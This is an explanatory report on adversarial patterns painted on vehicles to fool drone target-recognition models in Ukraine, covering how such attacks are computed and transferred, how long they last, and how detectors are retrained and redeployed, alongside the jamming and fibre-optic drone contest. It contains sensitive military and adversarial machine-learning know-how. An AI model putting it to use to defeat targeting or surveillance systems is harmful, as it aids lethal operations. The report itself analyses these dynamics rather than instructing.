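# Model retraining and the useful life of adversarial attacks in wartime

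## Adversarial attacks, model updates and what ends an attack's usefulness

An adversarial attack is an input computed to make a machine-learning model err. In a laboratory, the input may be a digital photograph with a few altered pixels. In war, it is usually a physical pattern printed or painted on a vehicle so that a drone's image-recognition software fails to detect the vehicle. The pattern exploits the model as it was when the attacker computed the pattern, but the model can later be updated.

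In Ukraine, the models change quickly because so much depends on the drones that carry them. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported an estimate by Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, that drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. Both armies revise their drones, jammers and guidance software within weeks or months. Anyone deciding whether to make an adversarial pattern, or whether to worry about one, has to judge how long it would keep working.

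### How an image model learns, and how a pattern makes it fail

The software at issue is a detector, which locates and names the objects in a picture. Engineers build one by collecting pictures in which people have labelled the objects, running them through a neural network and measuring how far its answers fall from the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this measure by its usual name, the loss function. Training means adjusting the network's weights to make the loss as small as the engineers can get it. The weights are numbers that set how strongly the network responds to each feature of a picture. Geert De Cubber, a roboticist at Belgium's Military Academy, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL in June 2026 that the algorithm learns for itself which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label. After training, the weights stay the same until somebody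 trains the model again.

Engineers train a vision model by computing which changes to its weights would improve its answer for a given image. An attacker can use the same kind of calculation, with the weights fixed, to find changes to the image that would make the answer wrong. One well-known result is a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern led a vision model to label it a rifle. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the early 2020s by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, opens with this example.

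Armies would rather hide their trucks from a detector than have it mistake them for something else. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patterns to lower a detector's "objectness" score, its confidence that any object is present, and printed them for use on and around a car. In digital tests, strips laid around the car worked best. Outdoors, a patch on the roof held up better because the camera could see it more consistently.

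*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) sorts attacks into changes too faint for a person to notice, local patches, and schemes that cover the whole object. Detectors withstand the faint kind fairly well, so patches and full paint schemes are the ones that matter for vehicles. When Zhang and Hartnett's team filmed a Jeep from a drone, though, patches that had cut detection to nearly zero in digital tests stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team concluded that such attacks posed less of a threat than the academic literature implied. But they were considering high-altitude surveillance, and a small attack drone ends its flight much closer to the vehicle, where its camera may be able to resolve the pattern.

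A pattern can also fool a model even if nobody computed it. Models are unreliable on images unlike those they trained on, which are called out of distribution. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, applies the term to the striped paint that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a summary from his Radionavigation Laboratory, attributes the weakness to "brittleness", meaning that the model relies on a few specific features, which paint can hide. Military detectors may be especially brittle because their makers deliberately keep them narrow. De Cubber gives the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to generalise to school buses.

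Simple tricks are common outside war too. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had disguised. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation.

This difference affects how long a pattern stays useful. A computed attack depends on the model's weights, which any retraining changes, even if the engineers don't know about the attack. An out-of-distribution pattern depends on a gap in the training pictures, which remains until similar pictures are added. The two overlap in practice because a computed patch is also unlike anything in the training pictures, so it may still cause some trouble after its computed effect has gone.

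### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Woo and Lee assumed this, as laboratory studies often do, because it shows the worst case. At the front, the closest equivalent would be a recovered drone with a readable memory. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most feed it images and observe the outputs. Most real cases fall between the two. For example, the attacker might know which family of detector the other side uses but not have its weights.

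An attacker who cannot examine the target model trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the same task, and computes the pattern against that. If the pattern also fools the target, it transfers. According to NIST, transfer happens because models trained for the same task tend to learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes of object. The effect can be strong. In a test on small everyday images, Zhang and colleagues cut a model's accuracy from 73 per cent to 8 per cent with a white-box attack and to 18 per cent with a black-box one.

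To an attacker, a retrained model is a new model that resembles the old one, so surviving an update is a kind of transfer from the old weights to the new ones. Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to defence, proposing that a military switch to a separately trained model if it suspects its weights have been stolen. The enemy's white-box attack would then become a weaker black-box one.

### Why drones carry target recognition

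A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera, usually through goggles. Many carry explosives and fly into the target. The pilot relies on radio links for both commands and video, and electronic warfare targets both. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer, call sign "Secret", who compares a drone's signal to a song from a loudspeaker. A jammer can drown out the song with a bigger speaker or, if the listener still catches the words, play a second rapper at the same speed. Some of the Russian drones his unit faces are programmed to fly on when jammed, and others to return to where they last had a signal. If an FPV pilot closing on a truck loses the picture in the last stretch, the drone usually misses. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker quoted by WhoWhatWhy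 in 2025, said only about 10 per cent of human-controlled attack drones hit their targets, and blamed human error and jamming for most of the failures.

One remedy for jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind it, which leaves no radio link to jam. The other is to have software take over from the pilot for the last few seconds of flight. Terminal guidance stores an image of a target that a person has already chosen and steers the drone towards it, even if the link is lost. Target recognition goes further and finds and identifies objects in the camera image by itself. A deceptive pattern threatens target recognition most directly. It is less clear how a pattern would disrupt terminal guidance, which follows whatever the pilot selected, including any pattern on it.

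Accounts differ on how well this software worked in 2025. In the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives an average range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. The two accounts may well refer to different aircraft, since the manufacturer also said that guidance worked normally on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

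Drones have become more autonomous since then. By November 2025, a pilot had told reporters that his crew could not have hit one recent target without the added guidance (Reuters, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, found that both sides had fielded drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target with no operator.

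Humans are still involved in most of these targeting decisions. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. This limits what any pattern can do because, as Humphreys pointed out, a person easily sees through striped paint. The pattern is useful when software searches for targets, either because the drone's link to its operator is down or because one operator is overseeing several drones and looks only at what the software flags.

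### Shelf life, and the events that end it

The shelf life of an attack is the time from its first use until it no longer works against most of the systems it encounters. The threshold is most systems rather than all because an army does not update all its drones on the same day. Some crews fly with last month's model for weeks after others have switched, so a pattern that has stopped working on one stretch of road may still work on the next.

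Routine retraining can end an attack by accident, and the defenders may never learn that the attack existed. When engineers update a model because of a new camera, a change of season or a batch of new footage, the new weights may happen to lack the weakness that the attack exploited.

Developers can end an attack's usefulness through targeted retraining, in which they notice the pattern, gather pictures of it, label them correctly and train the model on them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with radar images. Their detector scored 57 per cent on a standard accuracy measure. When they placed a corner reflector, a metal shape that returns a bright echo, at the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32 per cent. After retraining with the reflectors present, it recovered to 56 per cent. This was an easy case, with one known object in one known position, and the reflector was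 an off-the-shelf object that had not been designed against the model. They nevertheless judged that updating a model against a detected attack is "often trivial", with the qualification that the update protects against that specific example.

A change of sensor or targeting method makes an adversarial pattern irrelevant, even though the pattern would still fool the old model. Paint that confuses a daylight camera may hardly show up on a thermal one, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommended combining several sensors. From 2024, both sides switched to fibre-optic drones for reasons unrelated to adversarial patterns. A human operator watches the target through these drones until impact, so there is no software for the pattern to fool.

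### Expiry or renewal

Two opposed conclusions follow from all this, and each has serious people behind it.

A software update can defeat an adversarial pattern only once there is a better model to send, and before that someone has to notice that the drones are missing trucks. Azhnyuk said that drone software can change "across the battlefield overnight", and Zhang and colleagues estimated that delivering an update takes hours. Putting a pattern on hundreds of vehicles is slower, so on one view frequent updates make crafted attacks obsolete before anyone can use them, because the model a pattern was built for may already be gone. The steps before delivery can take longer. Zhang and colleagues estimated that devising a fix takes days to weeks, and called the time needed to notice the problem "highly variable" because it depends on luck and on how often people spot-check the results. Humphreys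 thinks that retraining against striped paint would take thousands of images.

The rival view is that the same speed helps the attacker. Humphreys told RFE/RL that any one paint job would have a "brief shelf life", but that the Russians could then change the scheme and start the cycle again. Brave1's spokesman described a similar cycle, with Russian forces continuously testing new camouflage and Ukrainians continuously adapting. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst whom Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed, says of jamming that "any advantage you get is temporary", and he expects the cycle to go on. An attacker with a surrogate model can retrain it as fast as the defender retrains the original. But repainting real trucks takes labour, and it is hard to tell from a burnt-out truck whether software or a pilot found it, so the attacker may not know that a pattern has failed.

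Four quantities would decide between them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who gains when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| D, response time | Days from an attack's first use until most opposing drones carry a model that defeats it | Attacker |
| R, renewal time | Days from an attack's failure until a working replacement is in the field | Defender |
| U, update interval | Days between routine retrainings of the deployed model | Attacker |
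| s, survival rate | Chance that an attack still works after one routine retraining | Attacker |

The share of time the trucks have cover depends on the ratio of D to R. If the defender needs thirty days to counter each pattern and the attacker needs ten to replace it, the trucks have cover three-quarters of the time, no matter how many patterns the defender counters. If the defender needs ten days and the attacker thirty, the trucks have cover a quarter of the time.

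The claim that attacks expire before use depends on U and s rather than D, because D starts only when the first painted truck goes into the field. Suppose a pattern takes a month to get from the computer onto the vehicles and the defender retrains every ten days. The pattern must then survive about three updates before it protects anything. If s is close to 1, those updates hardly matter, and even weekly retraining could fail to defeat the pattern. If s is low, few patterns would still work by the time the vehicles encountered a drone.

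## How fast drones and jammers answer each other in Ukraine

The contest between drones and jammers is a good place to look for a realistic value of D, because it has run for years and many people have tried to time it. Their estimates of the countermeasure cycle, the time from one side's new technique to the other side's working countermeasure, range from two days to six months. Much of that spread arises because people use the term for different intervals.

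### What the published estimates time

At a 2023 conference on electronic warfare, Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, who ran the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre, said that anyone producing version 1.1 had eight weeks before version 1.2. Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve captain and technology entrepreneur, told the same audience that whatever he showed them would be obsolete in two months, according to Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023). Crawford was describing an upgrade schedule. A new version doesn't necessarily defeat any enemy technique, and a technique can outlast several versions.

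Other estimates of the upgrade cycle are shorter. In a June 2025 press release about a deal to share Ukrainian battlefield data, the UK government said drone technology was evolving "on average, every six weeks", but gave no basis for the number. Oleksandr Yakovenko, whose company TAF Industries makes up to 100,000 FPV drones a month, says Ukrainian firms iterate weekly. He had reason to pick a flattering number, because *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) reports that he was replying to the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, who had dismissed Ukraine's drone industry as housewives with 3D printers.

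Estimates of how long it takes to answer an enemy technique tend to be longer. In early 2026 David Axe, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, cited two estimates from the previous summer. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, concluded that both sides were developing new drones and new defences every two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought the cycle typically took a few months but sometimes a few weeks, as when the Russians experimented with frequencies. Axe first puts the cycle at a few weeks, then calls it 12 times faster than an American cycle of three or four years, which works out at three or four months. A Major Tolstoluzhsky, quoted in the undated press article *Fighting flight*, says there is a major change in jamming or drone practice every eight to 12 weeks.

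Defense.info's unsigned analysis *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) claims that Russian changes follow Ukrainian ones by three to six months, but this claim deserves little weight. The same article says Russian forces needed a month or more to counter an innovation in early 2023 and two or three days by 2024–2025. Both could be true if one unit can improvise a fix in days while a change across the army takes months, but the article doesn't make that distinction or list the cases behind its numbers. It also says that Ukrainian fibre-optic drones forced Russia to develop its own, and later that Russia moved first.

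Some figures describe how long an idea takes to reach the front. Schwennesen and colleagues put Ukraine's innovation loop at six months on average, a figure their footnote attributes to one person, the director of a firm that makes underwater and surface drones, speaking in March 2025. Boats may well take longer to revise than quadcopters. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, published in June 2026, quote a description of products moving from prototype to the front "within weeks". Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre that drew on interviews with 38 Ukrainians and Australians, gives four to six weeks for major modifications to long-range strike drones and describes FPV drones as changing faster. One interviewee said that changes came weekly.

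Only the newest figure in this section comes from a count. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reported on 3 December that Ukraine was intercepting 77.4 per cent of Russia's jet-powered attack drones, up from between 50 and 60 per cent at the start of the summer. The 77.4 per cent figure is from the Ukrainian General Staff. The rise suggests that Ukraine's countermeasures spread over five or six months and were still incomplete, since more than a fifth of the drones were getting through.

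The rest are impressions from well-placed people, and none comes with a list of dated episodes that somebody else could check. *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies* (Chen, 2026) still lists the rapid loss of an innovation's first advantage among the hypotheses for future testing. Memory also biases these impressions toward short cycles, because a technique that the other side answered in three weeks makes a good story, while one that it never answered has no cycle to report.

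An analyst can still use these numbers by matching each to the right quantity. Crawford's eight weeks is evidence about U, the update interval, though it covers radios and airframes as well as vision models. Bendett's and Kirichenko's ranges are closest to the time until a first working answer, so they are a lower bound on D, which also includes the time for the answer to reach most of the drones. The time between an answer's first use and its widespread use can be very long, as three dated episodes show.

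### Changes of radio frequency

FPV drones are easy to jam because their control links use civilian technology with a weak signal, and a drone nearing its target may be closer to the jammer than to its pilot. In 2023, according to Molloy, they mostly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands, so a jammer had little spectrum to cover. Portable and trench jammers brought them down in large numbers.

The Ukrainian answer, which spread in spring 2024, was two pieces of firmware (the software inside a device) called MILELRS and MILBETA. Programmers had adapted them from civilian programs, and soldiers could load them onto the kinds of receivers and flight controllers they already used. The firmware encrypted the link, let crews change its frequencies and could switch channels automatically. Schwennesen and colleagues write that Ukrainian drones stopped falling out of the sky and that the Russians had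 to switch to jamming the video signal.

This answer was a software change, so it could spread quickly without new parts. Schwennesen and colleagues cite a report covering February to July 2022 as their source on the jamming that the firmware overcame. If the jamming dates from then, the problem was well over a year old when the firmware spread. That is hard to reconcile with a cycle of weeks, unless the cycle is counted from when the programmers already have a solution.

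Russia changed tactics by switching to video jamming, and Ukraine had only partly countered this by 2026. Some crews moved their video up to 10–12 gigahertz, where it is harder to pick out among the many satellite signals. Others flew relay drones, which protect the ground station from the worst of the jamming but reduce picture quality. Many switched from analogue to digital video, which can hop between frequencies. All of these measures require hardware, and soldiers have to do extra work to make the parts function together.

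Control links meanwhile spread across the spectrum. Molloy found that by 2024–2025 they ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and the armies did not have enough jammers along the front to cover it all. This spread took a year or more and was mostly a hardware change, because a drone needs a suitable radio and antenna for each band. Armada International's *Band on the Run* explains that the limited antenna space and power on a small aircraft restrict how far this can go.

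Changing frequency is far quicker within the bands that a radio already covers. An Armada International source said that Russian operators are good at finding a drone's frequency, but that when the pilot changes it, they have to switch the jammer off and restart it on the new frequency. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) found that some drones could change frequency in flight by August 2025, and that the mix of frequencies varied along the front. "They changed frequency" can therefore mean a switch that takes seconds, firmware that took more than a year to arrive, or a new radio. Kirichenko's example of a cycle that shrank to weeks was Russians trying out frequencies, which may not have required any invention.

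An army may not adopt a countermeasure even when one is available. The Russian developer Aleksandr Barashkov saw the need for an encrypted control link in 2023, before Ukraine's own encrypted links had spread. His group built one, called Kuznechik, but he says military buyers first derided it. It later did well in combat in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukraine invaded in August 2024. In the meantime, Russian units kept flying mass-produced drones with poorly configured civilian radios, and Ukrainians set their jammers to exploit them.

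### Fibre-optic control

As early as 2022, the company of one of Molloy's interviewees built a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable. The interviewee said the problem was the price of the cable, at $1,000 for 500 metres.

Russia made fiber-optic drones work at scale, and Ukraine followed. The dates below come from Molloy, the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), and Euromaidan Press's *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025).

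| Event | Date | Time since first documented use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documents Russian fibre-optic drones | 7 March 2024 | – | Molloy |
| Ukrainians replicate them | Mid-March 2024 | One week | Molloy |
| Russia deploys a model at scale, in Kursk | August 2024 | Five months | Kyiv Independent |
| About one in ten Ukrainian drone units uses them effectively | March 2025 | One year | Kyiv Independent |
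| Ukraine's commander-in-chief concedes that Russia leads in quantity and range | August 2025 | 17 months | Euromaidan Press |

This table can support a cycle of one week or of well over a year, depending on the entries chosen. Even the starting point is uncertain, since 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber* (2026) puts the first Russian use in 2023.

The delay came more from supply and practice than from a lack of ideas. Beskrestnov said in RFE/RL's *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War* that Ukraine's first tests went badly because of problems with the coils, though at least six manufacturers later had usable versions. A Ukrainian team commander with the call sign Skhid received his first fibre-optic drones towards the end of the 2024–25 winter. That spring his team was still testing several makes and used them only when it had to. Most of the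 cable came from China, and its price mattered a great deal. The interviewee's price of $1,000 for 500 metres works out to $2 a metre. A 50-kilometre spool later sold for $300, or about half a cent a metre, before rising to around $2,500 in 2026.

Copying the Russian drone gave Ukraine a similar weapon but did not protect Ukrainian trucks from Russian drones. Protecting the trucks required physical defenses. In May 2025 the Kyiv Independent listed shooting the drones down, entangling them or blocking their path, and both armies hung netting over supply roads. Videos soon showed Russian drones flying in under the netting. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s fiber-optic drones dodge jamming, but Ukraine hunts them* reports that Ukrainians also began looking for the drones by heat and sound, because radio detectors cannot pick up a drone that transmits nothing. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general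 writing for the Lowy Institute, adds interceptor drones to the list and says the Russians adapted to them very quickly by flying higher, repainting their drones and taking evasive action.

Fiber-optic drones differ from earlier developments in the radio contest because faster or cleverer jamming cannot counter them. A jammer works by putting noise into a receiver through its antenna, and a drone that takes its commands through a fiber-optic cable has no radio link for the noise to enter. Doubling the jammer's power, widening its bands or retuning it every hour would not stop the drone. Ukraine and Russia had both invested heavily in jammers to protect vehicles during 2024, and that equipment was useless against these drones.

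The contest between radio drones and jammers continued, because most armies cannot replace every drone at once. A soldier quoted in United24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* said that fibre-optic drones made up 20 to 30 per cent of Russian sorties in his unit's area and more than half in some others. If a technique's shelf life ends when it stops working against most of the systems it meets, fibre alone had ended the jammer's shelf life on some stretches of the front but not on others. This change can also reverse. By 2026, with cable prices up roughly eightfold, a buyer told 404 Media that fibre-optic drones were in use "not as much as it used to be". Jammers become useful again where radio drones return, because radio links are still vulnerable to noise.

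### Terminal guidance against jamming

Terminal guidance took much longer to become dependable. The Ukrainian company Twist Robotics had been developing ways to train such software since 2022. Its chief executive, Viktor Sakharchuk, dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine to March 2024, the same month Beskrestnov documented the Russian cable. Interest in the AI-guided drones had collapsed by June.

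Sakharchuk says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that a company had started selling cheap do-it-yourself kits without any training, and that units set them up badly, saw the guidance miss and stopped buying. A simple system cost about $150 per drone, according to Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, but soldiers who had paid for one that failed were reluctant to buy another. The software was also weak. In 2025 a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with a vehicle crossing uneven ground.

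Fibre-optic cable made the problem less urgent because it provided a clear picture all the way to the target, so a person could do the aiming. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, thought fibre was far more effective than AI-based targeting, which often failed on unusual cases. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian engineers had weighed both options, and that AI guidance was less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware.

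By August 2025, some radio drones could acquire targets automatically after losing their link, according to Ukrainska Pravda. By June 2026, Horowitz and colleagues could cite the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance system that keeps working on its own if jamming cuts the data link. That was about four years after Twist's work began. This answer to jamming required both software and added hardware, and it also depended on tactics, because crews had to learn when to trust it. A new software version could reach a drone in minutes, but that helped little if the crew had chosen to leave the feature off or not to buy it.

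### What carries over to attacks on vision models

Retrained models will probably also take time to spread after the first one appears. If one Ukrainian company trains a model that recognises trucks under a new paint scheme, most of the drones over the road may go on missing them for months. The delay could be short if the model runs on the computers already in the drones, because it would then be more like the MILELRS firmware, which spread in a season, than like fibre, which needed factories. But quick adoption can't be assumed, because units that had a bad experience with one supplier's guidance software turned away from the whole category.

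Just as fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming, a drone can avoid being fooled by a painted pattern if it uses a sensor that does not respond to paint. Something close to this happened in late 2025. Russian armoured columns used thick fog to advance on the city of Pokrovsk, because most Ukrainian drones still had daylight cameras. Ukrainian units then began fitting thermal cameras to a significant share of their small drones. Russian gains peaked at around 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. Axe credits the cameras, though weather and heavy Russian losses could account for some of the fall. The change in hardware took weeks or a couple of months and did not depend on retraining a model to see through fog.

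Jamming is nearly as easy to recognize as fog. A jammer's operator often sees within seconds whether the drone veers off, drops or keeps coming. The pilot also knows, from a frozen picture or from the firmware, which can display interference as it happens, as GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes. Each flight therefore shows both sides whether the jamming worked.

A pattern on a truck gives neither side that kind of result. If the truck returns, its crew cannot tell whether the software missed it, a pilot chose another target or no drone was there. On the drone's side, the detector's output is the same for a missed truck as for an empty road. Ordinary errors make the pattern's effect even harder to spot. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said in 2025 that trees confused the targeting software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. Engineers who expect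 such mistakes could blame the same causes for a run of missed trucks.

A jamming team can learn in an afternoon whether a change works, but an army that judged painted patterns by truck losses alone would learn much more slowly. Suppose drones destroy plain trucks on 10 per cent of trips and a pattern halves that to 5 per cent. By a rough calculation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large a difference with a conventional statistical test, the army would need about 430 trips by painted trucks and as many by plain ones, on comparable roads and days.

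Drone crews can find out whether a pattern is working more easily than the truck's owners can, though. Crews can keep their video, so once someone suspects a pattern, they can search the recordings for trucks that the software failed to mark. The truck's owners can try to intercept the video, which Schwennesen and colleagues describe as an increasingly common practice, but digital links make this difficult. Even a clear feed would not necessarily show what the software detected. If the drone has lost its link, which is when a pattern matters most, there may be no feed to intercept. The owners can also watch the enemy's propaganda. Ryan notes that the Russians study Ukrainian videos on social media to assess new interceptors, and a published clip of a drone homing in on a painted truck would help the truck's owners assess their pattern in the same way.

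Jamming also doesn't depend on which version of the vision software a drone carries, because noise on the right frequency drowns out a weak receiver regardless. Even weekly updates to that software would not affect the jamming, but they may break a computed pattern by accident. The long life of some jamming techniques is therefore poor evidence that s, the chance of surviving a retraining, is high. A pattern also puts less pressure on engineers to respond, since it only makes software miss some trucks that a pilot could still see, whereas jamming brought down so many drones that engineers had to respond.

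Bendett's two weeks to three months is a reasonable guess for the part of D between recognising a pattern and having a first working answer, provided the answer is software that the drones can already run. D also includes the time to recognise the pattern and the time to spread the answer, and the jamming contest offers little guidance on recognition time. The same problem applies to R, probably more severely, because the painted trucks' owners have less evidence to examine. They could keep driving for a long time with a pattern that no longer works.

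## How a drone's vision model is retrained and delivered to the front

If Russian trucks start to carry a pattern that Ukrainian target recognition misses, somebody has to notice the misses, collect and label pictures of the pattern, retrain and test the model, and load it onto the drones, including those already packed in crates. The response time, D, covers all of these steps, until most drones can find those trucks again. Drone makers tend to advertise the loading step, which takes minutes and is probably the shortest.

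### Which drones need a new model

Many AI-guided drones would need no retraining, because their software doesn't have to recognize trucks. CSIS describes the terminal-guidance module that Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, makes for FPV drones. The pilot finds a truck in the picture and flips a switch, a red square appears around it, and the module flies the drone into the truck. VGI-9, another widely used system, locks on to a point that the pilot picks. A striped truck may even be easier to follow than a plain green one, since tracking software needs contrast. But The Fourth Law's module includes a neural network that keeps refining the target's edges, and a pattern that breaks up the truck's outline might interfere with that.

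The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a drone kit whose model is trained to recognise infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks on its own from a kilometre away. If trucks are painted in a way that its training pictures don't include, the model may miss them, and the company would have to retrain it.

The US-made Hornet attack drone falls between the two. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the operator selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone strikes it. A pattern could keep the software from flagging a truck but probably wouldn't stop the strike once the operator had selected the truck.

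Another design gives the drone fresh pictures of its target, so it doesn't rely on learned categories. In a trial that the Kyiv Independent described in November 2025, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the images to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find that car. The pictures would show any new paint. But a person or other software must find the vehicle first, and a V-BAT costs about a million dollars.

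Drones with any of this software were rare until recently. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a per cent of the roughly two million drones it built that year. In *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, Litnarovych quotes Azhnyuk's September 2025 forecast that most drones at the front would have autonomy like his company's within six to nine months. Azhnyuk was selling the product, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* still describes AI on every front-line drone as a goal. Much of what has spread is terminal guidance, so an analyst estimating D should count only the drones that search for targets themselves or tell an operator where to look.

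### Noticing that the model fails

Zhang and colleagues based their timetable for fixing an AI system under attack on the history of radar and radio in the Second World War. They concluded that speed had mattered in recognising that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrawing it, and issuing a replacement. They fitted these steps to the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a standard military model of decision-making.

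In their version, detection is the only stage without a time estimate, because it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. A fix then takes days to weeks, and deploying it takes hours for software but weeks if people need training. These times are the team's estimates rather than measurements.

Detecting an attack could easily take longer than everything else, because people mostly check what the software finds. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues used, human analysts confirm the AI's positive detections. Nobody is assigned to check what it did not flag, so a pattern that causes misses gives the analysts nothing to review.

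Ukraine's own system may have a similar weakness. Vezha, the video service within the army's Delta battle-management system, uses AI to rank drone feeds by how much is happening in them, and puts feeds over relatively empty fields at the bottom. If the software fails to detect the trucks on a road, it might rank that feed as if the road were empty. When CSIS studied Vezha, though, human operators still did most of the classifying and logging, and anyone watching the feed would see the trucks.

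Statistical alerts would probably reveal an adversarial pattern only after the Russians had painted it on many trucks. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* repeats a 2025 ministry figure that Avengers, the Delta system's recognition software, could identify about 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video. It therefore misses about 30 per cent for ordinary reasons. If one truck in fifty carried a pattern that always worked, the detection rate would fall from 70 per cent to 68.6. Engineers would need to check about 17,000 trucks from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop with a conventional test. If one truck in five carried the pattern, the rate would fall to 56 per cent and about 180 trucks from each period would be enough.

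Spot checks work better against a rare pattern if it looks odd. A reviewer who examines 20 randomly chosen trucks a week has about a one-in-three chance each week of seeing a pattern carried by one truck in fifty, and would wait three weeks on average to see it. If the pattern is zebra stripes, one sighting is enough. Ukrainian developers may not have needed a spot check to discover the stripes in 2026, since photographs of striped trucks were circulating on social media by June. The same reviewer could see a pattern that resembled ordinary army camouflage many times without noticing it, because each missed truck would look like one of the 30 per cent that the model usually misses.

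### Finding and labelling the pictures

Ukraine has plenty of raw footage, but the few minutes that show the new pattern are hard to find. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports that the archive Ukraine opened to allies in March 2026 held more than two million hours of combat video and was growing by over five terabytes a day.

Humphreys estimates that retraining would take thousands of images, but one truck can supply many of them. Fifty ten-second clips, sampled twice a second, give a thousand images. Sampling more often adds little, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The developers need footage of trucks from different heights and angles and in different light, and they may have to wait for it while the pattern is rare.

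The closest example with a known timeline is Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook needs about a week to collect enough recordings, according to CSIS. Its engineers then train the model and update all the stations remotely. Collecting enough video of trucks may take longer, because a truck appears on video only if a drone is filming that road, while a loud drone can pass several microphones on a single flight.

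In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer with the pseudonym "Walrus", who builds AI for the drones of Ukraine's National Guard, said that labelling and cleaning data, along with training, was always among the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work. Others complained that battlefield footage varied widely in quality and that units kept it in separate databases. But Walrus was talking about building a whole dataset, and adding one pattern is a smaller job. At half a minute each, labelling 3,000 images would take 25 hours, which three people could finish in a little over a working day.

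The Avengers team had so much footage that it built models to help its annotators label it. A model that misses trucks with the new pattern will also fail to suggest labels for them. If the annotators overlook those trucks too, the detector would learn to ignore the pattern, because standard training treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background. That is worse than having no pictures of the trucks, so people have to search these frames and draw the boxes themselves.

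The Avengers team faced a related problem in 2022. It began as a group of volunteers who labelled video from fixed roadside cameras to track Russian columns. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, that footage and the models trained on it became much less useful, and the team had to start working with drone video, which showed vehicles at different angles and sizes. In response, it wrote common labelling rules, covering matters such as resolution and season, so that volunteers and private companies would label images the same way.

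Ukrainian and foreign companies can now train their models on those labels through Avengers Labs, a ministry platform with millions of annotated frames from combat flights. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* explains that a company submits its code and the training runs on the ministry's platform, so the company never receives the images. A drone maker can ask to train on footage that matches its own camera and flying height. If the ministry's annotators labelled a new paint scheme once, every company on the platform could use those labels, although each would still have to retrain its own model.

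The ministry also runs Brave1 Dataroom, a platform it developed with the US company Palantir. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to it, but that is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could repair a truck detector. The ministry mainly describes visual and thermal images of aerial targets, which companies use to build interceptors against Shahed-type attack drones.

### Training and testing

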